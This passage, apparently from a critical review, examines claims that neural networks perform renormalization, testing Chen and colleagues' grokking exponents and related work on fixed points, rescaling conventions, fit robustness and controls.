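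Gong and Xia (2026), in *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family*, extend the argument to continuous data. Under their theorem, the parameters of the trained output equal the renormalization fixed point of the data, assuming that this fixed point exists and that the correlation functions of the network's output stay the same throughout training. The conclusion depends heavily on the second assumption, which is a strong one because training changes the output. The fixed point also depends only on the inputs, while a network learns different features for different labels. Training the same network on the same inputs with new labels would show whether its features end up at that point.

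### Exponents from a network that groks

Chen and colleagues go further than any of these, because they merge hidden units in trained networks and compare the resulting numbers with separate measurements. They study grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early, then much later suddenly starts to get unseen examples right. Their task is addition modulo 97, where sums wrap around to 0 at 97. The network has one hidden layer of 500 units that square their preactivations. In 30 training runs, accuracy on unseen sums reached 99% between epochs 170 and 182 (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

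Chen and colleagues assign each hidden unit a single number, the sum of its squared weights. The coupling between two units measures how the training loss responds when both numbers change together. They place the units on a line so that strongly coupled ones are close, then merge neighbouring pairs into 250 blocks. Each block's number is the mean of its two units' numbers, and the coupling between two blocks is the sum of the four couplings between their units. They summarise each matrix of couplings by K₁ and K₂, the average coupling strengths between nearest and next-nearest neighbours. Using networks from 13 epochs and 5 strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), they fit a linear map from K₁ and K₂ before merging to their values after merging. The map's eigenvalues are 1.57 and −1.62.

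Each round halves the number of units, so the values 1.57 and 1.62 correspond to the exponents log₂ 1.57 = 0.65 and log₂ 1.62 = 0.69. Standard formulas from the theory of magnets convert these two exponents into five critical exponents.

| Exponent | What it describes in the network | From merging | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Variance of the loss between runs, before the transition | 0.556 | 0.549 |
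| β | Change in the total squared weights, after the transition | 0.503 | 0.545 |
| γ | Variance of the total squared weights, after the transition | 0.438 | 0.480 |
| ν | Narrowing of the transition for larger moduli | 1.444 | 1.400 |
| δ | Response of the squared weights to weight decay | 1.870 | 2.001 |

The differences are small, between 1% and 10%, but the five predictions rest on only two numbers, and both depend on a convention.

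Chen and colleagues list rescaling among the three steps of a renormalization but adapt only the other two. Their block variable is the mean of two numbers. Using the sum divided by √2 instead, as in the pairing of random hidden units, halves every block coupling. The eigenvalues become 0.79 and −0.81, so the two directions that grew now shrink. The exponents fall by exactly 1, to −0.35 and −0.31.

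The requirement that a fixed point exists settles this choice in a magnet, and it can do so here too. Multiplying all the couplings by 1.01 leaves the order of the units unchanged and raises every block coupling by 1%. If K₁ and K₂ determine the block couplings, as the fit assumes, then one eigenvalue at any fixed point with nonzero couplings must be exactly 1. Neither fitted eigenvalue is 1, so the grokking transition is not a fixed point of this map. To make it one, we would have to divide the block couplings by 1.57, one of the fitted eigenvalues. (The other won't work because its direction has components of opposite sign, and K₁ and K₂ are both positive.) The eigenvalues are then 1 and −1.03, the exponents are 0 and 0.04, and ν is about 25, while the measured value is 1.40. This change in the blocking rule therefore removes the agreement in the table.

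The fit is also fragile. It uses 65 pairs of couplings but weights them so sharply towards the transition that the central point has 64% of the total weight and its four nearest neighbours another 33%. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is about 2.3, which is fewer than the three unknowns fitted for each block coupling. The comparison has no error bars, and repeating the fit on random subsets of the training runs would provide them.

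The direct measurements of α, β and γ each cover about a factor of three in distance from the transition. Over that range the fitted quantities change by less than a factor of two, so many smooth curves would fit as well as a power law. The theory also predicts that the weight variance diverges at epoch 145, but the measured variance peaks at epoch 118.

Chen and colleagues have not tested whether their results depend on network size. To estimate the exponent ν, they vary the modulus and treat it as the system size, but keep the hidden layer at 500 units. If the map describes a real transition, networks with 250 or 1,000 hidden units should give the same eigenvalues, and merging four units at a time should give their squares, 2.47 and 2.61. They discuss a round with groups of four, but they get it by squaring the fitted map instead of merging again. When they order the units randomly as a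 control, the coupling no longer falls with distance. Running the whole fit on the random ordering would show whether the exponents depend on the geometry.

Chen and colleagues call their account an effective description and state several limits, including that training runs are not samples from thermal equilibrium. Their design is still the most useful one to copy, because others can repeat it with a different normalization, group size or width and check whether the numerical results hold.

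### What a loose analogy can do

An analogy with renormalization can fail these tests and still be useful. The review *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020) describes a generative network whose layers imitate the levels of a renormalization. The network identified independent collective variables of the Ising model and sped up the simulation of its states. The faster simulation is a benefit whether or not the network has a fixed point. The analogy is useful here if the network outperforms one of the same size without the hierarchy.

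De Mello Koch and colleagues hope to save computation in training by using the statistics of the data to sort weights into relevant and irrelevant ones, then setting the irrelevant ones to zero. They also point to average pooling in image-recognition networks, which replaces each 2 × 2 block of values by its mean, just as block averaging does. Erdmenger and colleagues suggest following the cumulants from layer to layer, which has already worked for random networks.

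Renormalization can be given credit that belongs to hierarchy in general. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick prove that a single hidden layer needs 2ⁿ units to multiply n numbers, while a deep network that multiplies them in pairs needs only about 4n. For 32 numbers that is 4.3 billion units against 128 (they print 160). The deep network is organised like a block-spin calculation, but it discards no fine detail and has no fixed point, and the proof does not use renormalization. They leave open whether the name "renormalization" matters, in the sense that ideas about fixed points lead to concrete insight into learning algorithms.

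### The pairing derivation on the same questions

The derivation that Antognini applied to untrained networks answers the first five questions directly.

| Question | Mehta and Schwab, trained stack | Gong and Xia | Chen and colleagues | Pairing random hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What merges? | Visible units into fewer hidden units, with learned weights | Nothing | Neighbouring units on a constructed line | Any two contributions, by addition |
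| Rescaling? | Automatic, since every unit is ±1 | A change of scale, for the data only | None | Division by √2 |
| Same map again? | No, each layer has its own weights | Not for the network | Possible but not tried | Yes, log₂N times |
| Fixed point? | Not shown | Assumed | Not shown, and at odds with the eigenvalues | Gaussian, derived |
| Exponents? | None | None | Two eigenvalues, compared with five fits | Departure falls as 1/N, measured slope −1.07 |
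| Control? | None | None | Random order, for locality only | Coins give the same result |

The ±1 coins in the last entry behave just like ReLU units in this derivation. This confirms the prediction, because the derivation is about sums of independent variables, and a random hidden layer is one example. The same result would refute a claim about what is special in neural networks. Because the derivation isn't specific to networks, the result gives no support to the idea that networks extract features by renormalizing their inputs.

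The network adds all its contributions in a single step, and the rounds of pairing exist only in the renormalization calculation.
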